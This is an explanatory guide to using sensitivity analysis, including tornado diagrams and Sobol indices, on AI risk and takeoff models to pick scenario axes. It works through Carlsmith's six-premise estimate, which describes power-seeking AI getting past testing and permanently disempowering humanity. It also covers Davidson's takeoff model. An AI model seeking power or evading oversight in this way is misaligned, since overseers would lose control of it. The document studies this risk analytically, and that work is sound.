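# Using sensitivity analysis of AI risk and takeoff models to choose scenario axes

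## Scenario axes and the models used to rank them

Scenario planning is a way of preparing for a future that nobody can forecast with much confidence. Planners write several contrasting accounts of how events might unfold, then check how a policy or strategy would fare in each. *Looking back on looking forward*, a literature review by the European Environment Agency, defines a scenario as a "consistent and plausible picture of a possible future reality". The term has referred to a formal tool since the late 1950s, when researchers at RAND, an American defence research institute, described alternative states of the world in which to compare weapons systems and military strategies.

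A scenario axis is an uncertain factor whose value distinguishes scenarios in a set. In a set about energy, for example, the price of oil might be high in some scenarios and low in others. Planners usually choose axes by discussion, but they can also find candidates through sensitivity analysis, which identifies the inputs to a numerical model that are responsible for the uncertainty in its result. Several researchers have built numerical models of the risk that AI causes a catastrophe and of AI takeoff, the passage from AI that can do a modest share of cognitive work to AI that can do all of it or more.

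### How planners choose axes

The UK Government's *Futures Toolkit*, a handbook for civil servants, describes the common procedure. A group lists the "drivers" that are changing its policy area, then spends 50 to 60 minutes placing them on a chart, with importance to the policy area on the vertical axis and uncertainty of outcome on the horizontal axis. The toolkit advises prioritising and acting on drivers that are important and fairly certain, tracking those that are uncertain but less important, and setting aside those that are neither important nor uncertain. The group then builds scenarios from the drivers that are both important and uncertain, which the toolkit calls critical uncertainties.

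Under the influence-and-uncertainty rule, a scenario axis must be both influential and uncertain. An influential factor with a known outcome is the same in every scenario, so it cannot be used to distinguish them. An uncertain factor with little influence produces scenarios whose differences do not matter to policymakers.

To build a two-by-two set with the toolkit, the group then takes at least ten critical uncertainties, describes each as a line between two opposite outcomes, and sorts them into two independent clusters, which become the axes. A government project on reaching net zero emissions by 2050 put social cohesion and institutional trust on one axis and growth and technological progress on the other.

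An AI example comes from the Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI*, a set of scenarios by a European think tank. Its two headline variables are whether AI-automated research drives rapid progress or progress levels off, and whether one dominant actor or many competing ones develop advanced AI. Crossing them gives four worlds, sketched here in the simplest terms:

| | One dominant developer | Many competing developers |
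|---|---|---|
| **Gradual progress** | Useful but limited AI, on terms that one supplier sets | Useful but limited AI, cheap and widely available, with misuse hard to police |
| **Fast progress** | One actor holds systems that do most of their own research | Rivals race with such systems and have little time for safety work |

The think tank's own set is more detailed than this grid, with five scenarios and two endings for each. The Centre for Future Generations says it started with 25 parameters, chosen because a change in them would alter major decisions on investment, research or international agreements. It cut these to nine by asking which were causally independent. It dropped job loss, for example, because that depends largely on how autonomous AI systems become, which another parameter already partly covered. Each of the nine could be true or false, which gives 512 combinations, and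 the team discarded the implausible and irrelevant ones through discussion.

Britain's Government Office for Science had the same problem on a smaller scale. The first version of its scenarios, built in 2023 with the help of more than 70 experts, had five axes and so 32 combinations of extremes (*AI Scenarios 2030*, 2026). Consistency checks reduced these to 13, and the experts voted for a final five. The 2026 edition has six axes: capability, distribution and model access, security, adoption, labour displacement and global cooperation. Every axis with two ends doubles the number of possible scenarios, so planners can use only a few axes, and a poor choice early on matters a lot.

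### What a model adds

Both AI exercises relied on informed judgment about which factors matter most, but that judgment is hard to inspect. The Centre for Future Generations concedes that views of what is plausible and relevant vary from person to person. The toolkit also warns that a workshop group may never have come across a wide enough range of drivers.

A shared diagram also doesn't guarantee a shared understanding. The observational study *Practicing the scenario axes technique* (2006) followed professional futurists at work and found that the axes did not align different perspectives the way scenario theorists often suggest they do. Three interpretations of the axes coexisted: backbone, building scaffold and foundation. For example, two people can agree that "speed of AI progress" belongs on the chart but have quite different ideas about what drives it and what it affects.

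A numerical model makes some of this explicit. Every factor is a number that somebody had to supply (an input, or parameter), and every link between factors is an equation, so a critic can point to the number or equation she rejects. An analyst can also measure an input's influence by changing it, running the model again, and seeing how much the result changes, if at all.

However, a model can rank only the factors it contains. If the modeller left out public trust, it will not appear in the ranking, however much it matters. I give this limit considerable weight because several axes in the government's list above have no counterpart in the models described next.

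### Three kinds of model

The simplest kind is the multi-premise decomposition, which estimates a risk by multiplying the conditional probabilities of a chain of premises. The best-known example is Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). Its chain has six links. By 2070 it becomes feasible to build AI systems that plan and act strategically at a high level; people have strong incentives to build them; building systems that don't seek power in unintended ways proves much harder than building attractive ones that do; some of the latter cause very large damage; the damage grows until humanity has lost control; and that loss amounts to an existential catastrophe. Six probabilities go in, each conditional on the premises before it, and their product comes out:

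P(catastrophe) = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅ × p₆

Carlsmith first put the total at about 5% and later raised it to above 10%. He says he gives numbers partly to make disagreement more productive.

The compute-centric takeoff model produces a length of time. Tom Davidson developed it in a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation. The outcome is the number of years between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and AI that could automate all of them. Davidson treats this as a distance to cover at a certain speed. The distance is the effective FLOP gap: how many times more effective compute it takes to train AI that can do 100% of cognitive tasks than AI that can do 20%. (A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer, and effective compute is physical computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use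 it.) The speed comes from three growth rates, because

effective compute in the largest training run = software efficiency × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

and when quantities multiply, their growth rates add. Davidson's best guess for the gap is a factor of 10,000, or four orders of magnitude. Human investment alone would cover about half an order of magnitude a year, so crossing takes eight years. The full model adds the contribution of AI itself, which automates a growing share of research and of the wider economy as the gap closes, and on best-guess inputs this brings the figure down to about five years. Other inputs include the compute that would have sufficed to train fully capable AI with 2020 algorithms, how fast returns to research diminish, and how badly the tasks AI can't yet do hold up the rest.

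Models of the third kind focus on AI research that automates itself. Better AI does more of the research, which yields better algorithms and so better AI. The *AI Futures Model* (2025), from the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, estimates dates for milestones such as the full automation of coding and the arrival of superintelligence, AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, published a simpler model of this kind in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). Its inputs include how quickly software improvements get harder to find and how fast automation rises with effective compute, and its main output is the year in which AI does 99% of AI research and development. Human labour L enters the equations as L/(1 − f), where f is the automated share of the work, so each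 researcher counts double at f = 0.5 and a hundredfold at f = 0.99. Computing power for experiments can then become scarcer than labour, and the model has a separate term for it.

### Uncertain inputs and uncertain structure

One way a modeller can be wrong is about the value of an input. Davidson thinks the effective FLOP gap could plausibly be anywhere from one to eight orders of magnitude, and he can represent that uncertainty by giving the model a range instead of a single number.

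The second concerns the model's structure, meaning its inputs and the equations that connect them. Davidson's model has no input for training data, assumes that capabilities improve continuously with research effort, and leaves out delays between developing an AI system and deploying it. Widening the ranges of the existing inputs won't show the effect of a deployment delay, because the equations don't include one.

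Davidson adjusted the model's results by judgment, without a calculation, to account for what the model leaves out. The model's 10th percentile, median and 90th percentile were 0.8, 2.9 and 12.5 years, and his adjusted estimates were 0.3, 3 and 20 years. The median hardly changed, but the ratio of the 90th percentile to the 10th rose from about 16 to about 67. Another expert might have adjusted differently, but the change gives some sense of how much uncertainty can come from outside the model's inputs.

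Carlsmith worries that people may hesitate to assign very high probabilities to any premise, so splitting an argument into more premises tends to lower the final estimate. If someone never goes above 90%, five premises multiply to at most 59% and ten to at most 35%, though both lists may describe the same events. He also notes that catastrophe could happen without all six of his premises being true, which makes their product a lower bound.

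The usual remedy is to build the model another way and compare the results. METR concluded from its reduced version that the AI Futures Model's conclusions are fairly robust to simplification. This is reassuring about the details METR dropped, but less so about the central feedback loop, which both models share. Rebuilding can also change a result substantially. The AI Futures Project's new model puts full coding automation about three to five years later than its previous one did, in large part because the group now expects smaller research speedups before that point.

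### Measuring the spread and explaining it

Uncertainty analysis measures how much a model's results vary because of uncertainty about its inputs. Davidson, for example, obtained his percentiles by Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws a random value for every input from its range, runs the model, and repeats this many times. The resulting distribution of takeoff lengths doesn't show whether the difference between a one-year and a twelve-year takeoff comes mostly from the gap, from diminishing returns or from something else.

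Andrea Saltelli and colleagues, in *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (2017), describe sensitivity analysis as the study of how to apportion the uncertainty in a model's output to the different sources of uncertainty in its input. They argue that uncertainty analysis should ideally come first, because one has to estimate the output's uncertainty before dividing it up.

*Should statistics rescue mathematical modelling?* (2017) notes that economists often write "sensitivity analysis" for what others call uncertainty analysis, so a section with that title may give only a range of results without explaining what causes it. The discussion paper also suggests that one reason modellers skip both analyses is that, done candidly, they could show the result is too uncertain to be of practical use. Such uncertainty is less of a problem for choosing scenario axes, because a planner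 who wants contrasting scenarios can use a wide spread of results, provided she can find out what causes it.

Davidson's simple version, without AI automation, shows how the calculation relates to the influence-and-uncertainty rule. Takeoff time is the gap divided by the speed. At half an order of magnitude a year, a gap of one to eight orders of magnitude gives a takeoff time of 2 to 16 years. If researchers had narrowed their estimate of the gap to between 3.9 and 4.1, the range would be only 7.8 to 8.2 years. Each additional order of magnitude would still add two years, so the range would be narrower only because the gap was less uncertain.

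So the swing in the result combines two judgments that the workshop chart keeps apart. A wide swing marks an input that is both influential and uncertain, as an axis should be. An input can rank low because its value is well known and still matter enormously. The toolkit would have planners act on such a factor at once, so a low rank is a reason to leave it out of the axes but not to ignore it. The ranking also depends heavily on the ranges chosen for the inputs, so whoever sets them has a large influence on which inputs rank highest.

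### From model to axes

The method has four steps.

1. **Choose an outcome and set the ranges.** The outcome should be something the planner's decisions depend on, and the model has to be able to produce it. Davidson's can date the point at which AI could automate 30% of research and development. It cannot say when AI becomes superhuman at deception, which some planners would care about more.
2. **Vary the inputs.** The easiest way is to move one at a time and leave the others at their central values, which produces a bar chart known as a tornado diagram. Varying all of them together takes more computation and gives each input a share of the variance in the outcome.
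3. **Test the structure.** The analyst merges, splits, adds or removes parts of the model and looks at whether the same inputs still lead, because the way a modeller has carved up the problem can fix the ranking before anyone supplies a number.
4. **Turn the ranking into axes.** Inputs such as "returns to software research" need translating into circumstances that a policymaker would recognise, and inputs that tend to move together may belong on a single axis.

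The last step again requires judgment, and planners will usually need to add axes from outside the model. For example, none of the inputs in Davidson's summary describes how many developers share the frontier, which is one of the two main variables the Centre for Future Generations chose.

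## Choosing the outcome, setting the ranges and drawing a tornado diagram

Sensitivity analysis usually starts with one-at-a-time analysis, according to *Deterministic, Threshold and Scenario Analyses*, a set of teaching notes in health economics. The analyst first runs the model with every input at its central value. Then she sets one input to the low end of its range and then to the high end, records both results, and returns it to its central value before changing the next. A model with six inputs takes 13 runs. Each pair of results becomes a horizontal bar, and stacking the bars with the widest on top gives a tornado diagram.

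The ranking of inputs depends mostly on two decisions made before running the model: which result to look at and how far to move each input.

### Choosing the outcome

"The probability that power-seeking AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2070" works as an outcome because it specifies an event, a cause and a deadline, whereas "AI risk" is too vague. The definition of the outcome also affects how the inputs rank. A planner who wants to know the risk given that the relevant AI is feasible would drop Carlsmith's first premise, that building such AI will be feasible by 2070. This raises his estimate from 5% to about 8% and removes that premise's bar from the tornado diagram.

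The ranking of inputs can depend heavily on whether the outcome is a date, a duration or a probability, even with the same model and ranges. In Davidson's takeoff model without any AI automation, effective compute grows at a steady half an order of magnitude a year. If training AI able to do every cognitive task takes ten orders of magnitude more effective compute than today's largest training run (an illustrative figure), full automation is 20 years away. With a gap of four orders of magnitude, the takeoff fills the last eight of those years.

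| Input | Range | Years until full automation (20 at the centre) | Years of takeoff (8 at the centre) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to fully capable AI | 8 to 12 orders of magnitude | 16 to 24 | 8 throughout |
| Effective FLOP gap | 1 to 8 orders of magnitude | 20 throughout | 2 to 16 |
| Speed | 0.4 to 0.8 orders of magnitude a year | 12.5 to 25 | 5 to 10 |

Speed has the widest bar for the date, and the gap has the widest bar for the duration. The gap does not affect the date because it only determines how long before the end of takeoff AI becomes able to do 20% of the work. The distance does not affect the duration because increasing it delays the start and end of takeoff equally.

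Using a probability with a deadline as the outcome can hide the effect of inputs that change the date. For example, full automation arrives within 30 years at both ends of all three ranges, so a diagram of whether it meets that deadline would have no bars. Carlsmith's deadline of 2070 can have a similar effect. Evidence that moved the expected arrival of powerful AI from 2035 to 2040 would matter a lot in a model of dates, but would barely change the probability of arrival by 2070. One published model of AI automating its own research ranks its inputs differently for each of three outcomes.

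The analyst should choose the outcome based on the decision the planner faces. A ministry that needs emergency powers in place before a certain capability exists should use a date. A regulator worried that it can't write rules as fast as the technology changes should use a duration. If both matter, the analyst should draw two diagrams.

The analysis should also cover all the reasoning that leads to the outcome. *What do I make of your Latinorum?* (2012), a paper on auditing the models behind policy, warns against analysing one sub-model at a time. Carlsmith's 65% for the arrival of powerful AI, for example, rests on forecasts with inputs of their own, and a diagram that treats it as a single number hides those inputs. The paper also says that scenarios should enter a single analysis as one of its inputs. So a planner unsure whether takeoff will be fast or slow is better off entering speed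 as an input than drawing a diagram for each case.

### Setting the ranges

A range should express how uncertain the input is, and the analyst should be able to explain where it came from. In *Identifying Factors for the Sensitivity Analysis*, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) asks people who estimate the cost of government programmes to use well-documented, traceable sources of variation. It also tells them always to include the factors most likely to change, such as assumptions made for lack of knowledge. Nearly every input to an AI risk model is an assumption of that kind.

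Where data exist, the usual advice is to set an input's range to the two ends of a published 95% interval. Otherwise, according to *Case Study 5*, a workshop exercise on the method, the analyst can describe her uncertainty as a distribution and use symmetric percentiles from it, such as the 10th and 90th. Models of AI risk and takeoff mostly need this second approach. The analyst asks an expert for one number that the true value has a 10% chance of falling below and another that it has a 10% chance of exceeding.

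The ranges must use the same percentiles for every input. If uncertainty follows a bell curve, the range from the 10th to the 90th percentile is about 1.9 times as wide as the range from the 25th to the 75th. An analyst who used the wider range for one input and the narrower range for another would nearly double the relative length of the first bar through the choice of percentiles alone.

People also have reasons to bias their ranges. *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* reports a worry that modellers "massage" the uncertainty in their inputs to get a convenient output, and calls for a check on whether anyone has inflated or deflated that uncertainty. In most policy work, people are probably tempted to make ranges too narrow so that the result looks firm. When choosing scenario axes, they may instead be tempted to widen a favourite factor's range to get it on the chart.

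A common shortcut is to move every input up and down by the same percentage, often 20%. GAO says that simply varying factors by a subjective percentage is not useful and isn't a valid sensitivity analysis. The shortcut can help in checking a model because it shows how strongly the equations respond to a proportional change in each input. But it leaves out how uncertain the inputs are, which a planner also needs to know.

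The length of a bar can also depend on the units. The effective FLOP gap can be written as a factor of 10,000 or as four orders of magnitude. At half an order of magnitude a year, varying the factor by 20 per cent either way (8,000 to 12,000) gives a takeoff of 7.81 to 8.16 years, while varying the orders of magnitude by 20 per cent gives 6.4 to 9.6 years. The second bar is about nine times as long as the first, although only the units have changed, and both are far shorter than the bar for Davidson's actual range.

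### A worked example: Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith's product is a good model to practise on because the arithmetic fits on one line. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* gives its six premises these probabilities:

- Timelines, 65%. This is Carlsmith's own forecast of whether powerful AI becomes feasible by 2070.
- Incentives, 80%. The other 20% is mostly the chance that collections of specialised systems do the job instead of systems that plan strategically.
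- Alignment difficulty, 40%. Carlsmith is unsure both how hard it is to build systems that don't seek power and how often a dangerous one would get past testing.
- High-impact failures, 65%. The threshold is over a trillion dollars of damage. He expects warning shots first, but he is pessimistic about international coordination.
- Disempowerment, 40%. He sees a very big difference between a trillion dollars of damage, which he equates to about six Hurricane Katrinas, and a permanent loss of human control.
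- Catastrophe, 95%. He says he hasn't thought very much about this last step, from lost control to existential catastrophe.

The product is

p = 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051

or about 5%. Now move one premise away from its central value c to some other value x. The other five stay where they are, and their product is p/c, so

result = (p/c) × x

This is a straight line with slope p/c. The slope is steepest for the least probable premise: one extra percentage point on alignment difficulty adds 0.13 points to the result, while one on catastrophe adds 0.05. If x runs from a low value to a high value, the two ends of the bar are (p/c) × low and (p/c) × high, and the difference between them is

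bar width = p × (high − low) / c

Raising alignment difficulty from 20% to 80% therefore raises the result from 2.6% to 10.3%, while raising catastrophe from 90% to 99% raises it only from 4.9% to 5.4%. The first bar is about 16 times as wide as the second because its input range is 6.7 times as wide (60 points against 9) and each point raises the result 2.4 times as much.

Since p is the same for every bar, the bars differ only in (high − low)/c, the width of the range relative to the central value. In a pure product, choosing the ranges and central values therefore determines how the premises rank. With the 20% shortcut, every bar would run from 4.1% to 6.2%, except the one for catastrophe, which can't rise to 114%, so the diagram couldn't rank the other premises.

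#### Ranges from the reviewers

Open Philanthropy, which employed Carlsmith, asked outside reviewers for their own probabilities, and twelve of the responses are public. Nine reviewers gave a specific number for all six premises. Of the other three, Nate Soares, who put the total risk above 77%, merged the later premises into one, David Wallace gave no figure for catastrophe, and an anonymous computer scientist mostly gave bounds. The ranges below leave out the highest and lowest of the nine answers on each premise. The central values are Carlsmith's.

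| Premise | Central value | Range | Result at low end | Result at high end | Bar width (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disempowerment | 40% | 20% to 90% | 2.6% | 11.6% | 9.0 |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 15% to 75% | 1.9% | 9.6% | 7.7 |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 30% to 90% | 2.4% | 7.1% | 4.7 |
| Timelines | 65% | 30% to 77% | 2.4% | 6.1% | 3.7 |
| Incentives | 80% | 50% to 90% | 3.2% | 5.8% | 2.6 |
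| Catastrophe | 95% | 70% to 98% | 3.8% | 5.3% | 1.5 |

To draw the diagram, the analyst puts a vertical line at 5.1% and lays each bar across it in this order. Most of the disempowerment bar lies to the right of the line, so new evidence about disempowerment could raise Carlsmith's estimate by more than it could lower it. The reverse is true for catastrophe, because most of that bar lies to the left.

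The top two inputs are too close to rank. Disempowerment has the longest bar on an ordinary scale, but varying it across its range multiplies the result by 4.5, while varying alignment difficulty multiplies it by 5. Alignment difficulty would therefore have the longest bar on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances stand for equal ratios. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so a bar's length on that scale depends only on the ratio of the high value to the low value, not on the central value. An ordinary scale suits a planner who is weighing the risk against other risks, while a logarithmic scale suits one who doesn't yet know whether the risk is nearer 0.1% or 10%.

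On the ordinary scale, the ranking also depends on the central values. Replacing Carlsmith's numbers with the nine reviewers' medians, while keeping the ranges the same, raises the total to 9.6% and puts high-impact failures slightly ahead of alignment difficulty. The reviewers' median for alignment difficulty is 65%, compared with Carlsmith's 40%, so the same 60-point range is smaller relative to its centre.

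The choice of whom to ask matters at least as much. Good Judgment, a forecasting company, later put the same questions to 21 superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments. Their combined median was 5% for disempowerment and 40% for catastrophe, both below the low ends in the table. Widening the ranges to include all of their medians moves catastrophe from last place to fifth, above incentives, and increases disempowerment's lead.

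Ranges also go out of date, and all nine reviewers had answered by mid-2023. A planner who now sets the timelines probability at 95%, with a range of 90% to 99%, would get a total of 7.5% and a timelines bar only 0.7 points wide, the shortest of the six.

A range that comes from a panel measures how far people disagree, which is only a stand-in for uncertainty. The range would be narrow if nine experts had all read the same flawed argument, and wide if they interpreted a vague premise differently. Vague premises are a real concern here, since several reviewers asked Carlsmith for clearer definitions.

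### What the diagram cannot show

Moving one input at a time is useful because the analyst knows what caused any change in the result. *Sensitivity analysis methods in the biomedical sciences* (2020) notes that if the result differs from the baseline, the input she moved must be responsible, at least at that combination of input values. Most of what a tornado diagram misses occurs at other combinations.

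**Interactions.** Two inputs interact when the effect of changing both differs from the sum of the effects of changing each alone. *Sensitivity analysis in real options studies* (Kozlova and Yeomans, 2026) points out that one-at-a-time methods miss this even in a formula as simple as quantity × price. Carlsmith's estimate is also a product. Raising alignment difficulty to 75% adds 4.5 percentage points to his total, and raising disempowerment to 90% adds 6.4. Adding both increases to his total gives about 16%, but changing both inputs together gives nearly 22%.

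| | Disempowerment 20% | Disempowerment 40% | Disempowerment 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alignment difficulty 15%** | 1.0% | 1.9% | 4.3% |
| **Alignment difficulty 40%** | 2.6% | 5.1% | 11.6% |
| **Alignment difficulty 75%** | 4.8% | 9.6% | 21.7% |

A tornado diagram shows only the middle row and middle column of this table. It leaves out the four corners, which is a drawback for scenario work because they are the four worlds of a two-by-two scenario grid. An analyst can fill in such a table for any pair of inputs, but six inputs make 15 pairs, and the tables would still leave out changes to three or more inputs at once.

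*Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* expresses the same gap as a volume. If the ranges are the sides of a box with the central values in the middle, one-at-a-time runs never leave the ball that just touches the box's faces. That ball fills about half the box with three inputs and 0.25% of it with ten. With Carlsmith's six it would fill about 8%, and the runs cover only a few lines inside it. The bars in the tornado diagram stay between 1.9% and 11.6%, but moving all six premises to the low ends of their ranges gives about 0.1%, and moving them all to the high ends gives 41%. Carlsmith's own low-end and high-end tests ran from about 1% to about 40%.

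A tornado diagram varies one premise while holding the other five fixed, which assumes that evidence about one has no bearing on the others. Carlsmith warns that people may treat his premises as less correlated than they are, because it is hard to imagine fully updating on the earlier ones. One reason he doubts there will be high-impact failures is that he expects warning shots, and his hope of avoiding disempowerment depends on the world responding effectively after a disaster. How well governments respond to visible failures would plausibly affect both premises. If a poor response puts both at the high ends of their ranges and a good one puts both at the low ends, the result ranges from 1.2% to 16%, wider than any bar in the diagram. Government response has no bar of its own because it isn't an input. Neel Nanda, one of the reviewers, suggested making warning shots a separate variable.

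*Time-dependent global sensitivity analysis of the Doyle-Fuller-Newman model* (2025), a paper on a battery model, describes the method as a coarse estimate of the model's slope around one reference point. At Carlsmith's central values, each extra percentage point on alignment difficulty adds 0.13 points of risk. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the more worried reviewers, gave six numbers that multiply to 44%, and at his values each extra point adds 0.58. So two people could agree about how uncertain alignment difficulty is and still disagree by a factor of four or five about how much resolving it would change the risk.

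In a pure product, the result changes linearly with each premise, so the two ends of a bar describe everything between them. In other models, the result can follow a curve. In the takeoff example, a speed of half an order of magnitude a year gives a takeoff of eight years. Doubling the speed cuts the takeoff to four years, and halving it lengthens the takeoff to 16. A bar from 4 to 16 doesn't show where between those ends the change is quickest. Kozlova and Yeomans compare the tornado with the spider diagram, which plots the result at several values of each input and so can show a curve. But a spider diagram has to move every input by the same percentages, so it has the same problem as the 20% shortcut.

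The worst case is an input whose effect changes direction within its range. In a model where racing between two AI developers is most dangerous when they are level, for example, the input might be one developer's lead, from two years behind to two years ahead. Both ends of the range give a low risk and the middle gives a high one. If the central value is a lead of zero, both results lie below the baseline, and if the two ends give the same risk, the bar has no width. Cook, Dhankhar and Cook, in *The CE Star*, say that tornado diagrams do not work well when both ends fall on the same side of the central result. Testing more points is an easy precaution. Crystal Ball, a spreadsheet tool from Oracle, tests five evenly spaced values of each input by default, partly to catch inputs like this one.

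### Signs of a badly made diagram

A reader can check most of the following without access to the model.

- The ranges don't appear beside the bars, or they appear without a source. Since the ranges largely determine the order, a tornado diagram without them is close to meaningless.
- Every range is the same percentage of its central value.
- The ranges come from different percentiles, or one of them includes an impossible value.
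- The outcome has no deadline or condition, such as "risk from AI" where the model calculates risk by 2070.
- A central value sits at or beyond one end of its own range. This usually means that the two came from different people. Carlsmith's 40% for alignment difficulty would be exactly at the low end if the range ran from the reviewers' 25th to their 75th percentile, and the bar would then extend only upwards.
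- The diagram has fewer bars than the model has inputs, with no explanation. The analyst may have left out small bars to save space, or she may never have varied those inputs.
- The model isn't a simple sum or product, and the analyst tested only the two ends of each range.
- The text turns bars into shares, as in "disempowerment accounts for 31% of the uncertainty". The widths in the Carlsmith example add up to 29 points, and disempowerment's nine points are 31% of that, but the figure has no meaning. The bars overlap and leave out everything that happens when two premises move at once.

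## Varying all the inputs at once

To work out what share of the uncertainty comes from each input, an analyst has to vary all the inputs at once. Global sensitivity analysis does this over each input's whole range, then divides the variance of the result (its average squared distance from the mean) among the inputs.

Saltelli and his co-authors have long argued that analysts should normally vary all the inputs at once. *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis* introduced the geometric case against moving one input at a time, and Saltelli (2016) warns that the practice can miss important factors altogether. *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* found that it is still common. Of the 280 highly cited papers reviewed, 41% used global methods and 34% moved one input at a time. One-at-a-time analysis is adequate for linear models, but only 7% of the models were clearly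 linear. In medicine, researchers often varied all the inputs together to get the spread of results, then ranked the inputs with a tornado diagram, which moves one at a time.

A model is more likely to crash when many inputs change at once, which gives modellers a practical reason to hesitate to vary them all. Saltelli and his colleagues count this in favour of global analysis because the crashes expose errors in the model.

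### Monte Carlo sampling

Monte Carlo simulation, the method behind Davidson's percentiles, draws every input at random in each run. It therefore needs a full probability distribution for each input, whereas a tornado diagram needs only two values per input. After 10,000 runs, the analyst can calculate the mean and percentiles from the results.

The error in the estimated mean shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so halving the error takes four times as many runs, however many inputs there are. By contrast, testing every combination of five values for each of ten inputs would take almost ten million runs.

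Random draws tend to leave clumps and gaps, which matters when the model is slow and the sample is small. Many analysts therefore use quasi-random sequences, which spread the points more evenly. The mathematician Ilya Sobol developed the best known of these, and the indices below are also named after him.

### First-order and total-order indices

Write Y for the result and Xᵢ for one of the inputs. The first-order index is

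Sᵢ = Var( E(Y | Xᵢ) ) / Var(Y)

E(Y | Xᵢ) is the average result when input i is fixed and the other inputs vary. The analyst calculates this average for many values of input i, then divides the variance of those averages by the variance of all the results. The index is the share of the variance in the results that she could expect to remove by learning the input's true value.

The total-order index works the other way round:

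Tᵢ = E( Var(Y | all inputs except Xᵢ) ) / Var(Y)

The analyst fixes every input except i and measures how much the output still varies. She averages this variance over many settings of the other inputs. The index is the share of the output's total variance that she would expect to remain if she knew every input except i.

Panin (2019), in *Risk of estimators for Sobol' sensitivity indices based on metamodels*, describes the decomposition that connects first-order and total-order indices. If the inputs are independent, the output's variance splits into one share for each input alone, one for each pair, one for each group of three, and so on, and the shares add up to 1. Six inputs give 63 shares. An input's first-order index is its own share, and its total-order index is the sum of every share that involves it. The difference between these indices measures the input's interactions with the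 other inputs.

An analyst should use the first-order index to decide which input to study first. She needs the total-order index to decide which inputs she can safely hold constant, because an input with almost no effect of its own may still matter a lot in combination with others.

### Three premises worked by hand

For a product of independent premises, the indices have exact formulas. Suppose a risk is the product of three probabilities, and the analyst is unsure about each:

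| Premise | Mean | Standard deviation | Coefficient of variation (c) | First-order index | Total-order index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 16 points | 0.2 | 0.035 | 0.072 |
| 2 | 50% | 25 points | 0.5 | 0.221 | 0.377 |
| 3 | 20% | 16 points | 0.8 | 0.565 | 0.735 |

The coefficient of variation is the standard deviation divided by the mean. The derivation takes three steps.

1. **Total variance.** The mean of the product is M = 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.08. The mean of a squared premise is its squared mean times (1 + c²), and for independent premises these multiply. Subtracting M² gives Var(Y) = M² × (Π(1 + c²) − 1), where Π means "multiply across all the premises". Here, 1.04 × 1.25 × 1.64 = 2.132, so the variance is 1.132 × M². The estimate has a mean of 8% and a standard deviation of 8.5 points.
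2. **First-order index.** With premise i held at x, the average result is x times the means of the other premises. As x varies, the variance of that average is M² × cᵢ². Dividing by the total variance gives Sᵢ = cᵢ² / (Π(1 + c²) − 1). For premise 3, this is 0.64 / 1.132 = 0.565.
3. **Total-order index.** With the other premises held fixed, the variance that premise i causes is its own variance times the square of their product. Averaging over the others multiplies the first-order index by (1 + c²) for each of them. For premise 3, this is 0.565 × 1.04 × 1.25 = 0.735.

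The means cancel out, so only the coefficients of variation matter, just as only the relative width of a range matters in a tornado diagram of a product. Premises 1 and 3 are equally uncertain in percentage points, but premise 3's first-order index is 16 times as large.

The first-order indices add up to 0.82. The remaining 0.18 of the variance comes from interactions, mostly the one between premises 2 and 3 (0.14). The effect of each of these premises depends on the value of the other, as with alignment difficulty and disempowerment in Carlsmith's product, so this share can't be attributed to either one alone. The total-order indices add up to 1.18 because each interaction is counted in full for both premises involved.

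A tornado diagram that moved each premise one standard deviation either way would have bars in the ratio 2:5:8, so it would rank the premises in the same order as both indices. Saltelli's objection therefore has little force against the ranking when the model is a pure product of independent premises. Global analysis is still useful because it gives each premise's share of the variance and the size of the interactions, which grow as the chain gets longer. With six premises that each have a coefficient of variation of 0.5, interactions would account for 47% of the variance.

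### What learning one input would buy

A first-order index gives a rough estimate of how much learning an input's true value would reduce uncertainty. Learning the true value of premise 3 would reduce the variance by 57% on average, and the typical standard deviation would drop from 8.5 points to 5.6. Learning premise 1 would bring it down only to 8.4. *The future of sensitivity analysis*, a position paper, lists this among the method's main uses under the name "data worth assessment", which means finding where new data would reduce uncertainty most.

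The reduction is an average, and a particular discovery can increase the uncertainty. If the probability of premise 3 turned out to be 60%, the standard deviation would rise to about 13 points because the uncertainty about premises 1 and 2 would be multiplied by a larger number. The index also assumes that research settles the question completely, and it ignores the cost of the research.

In decision theory, the value of information is how much better a decision-maker can expect to do by learning something before she chooses. It matches variance reduction only in special cases, such as when the loss from an error grows with the square of the error. Suppose a regulator will act on any risk above 1%, and every plausible value of premise 3 leaves the risk above 1%. She gains nothing from learning premise 3, even if it has a high sensitivity index. A factor chosen as a scenario axis should therefore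 be able to change a decision as well as the risk estimate.

### Estimating the indices by pick-freeze

Most models have no exact formula for the indices, so analysts usually estimate them with a method called pick-freeze. It needs far fewer runs than applying the definition directly. Choosing 1,000 values of an input and averaging over 1,000 runs for each would take a million runs per input.

1. Draw a table A with N rows, where each row holds one random value for each of the d inputs. Draw a second table B in the same way.
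2. Run the model on every row of both tables.
3. For input i, copy table B and replace its column i with column i of table A. Run the model on every row of this hybrid table, and do the same for each of the other inputs.
4. Compare the hybrid with table A. Matching rows share input i and nothing else, so if their results tend to rise and fall together, input i must be the reason. The covariance of the two sets of results, divided by the variance, estimates the first-order index.
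5. Compare the hybrid with table B. Matching rows differ only in input i. Half the average squared difference between their results, divided by the variance, estimates the total-order index.

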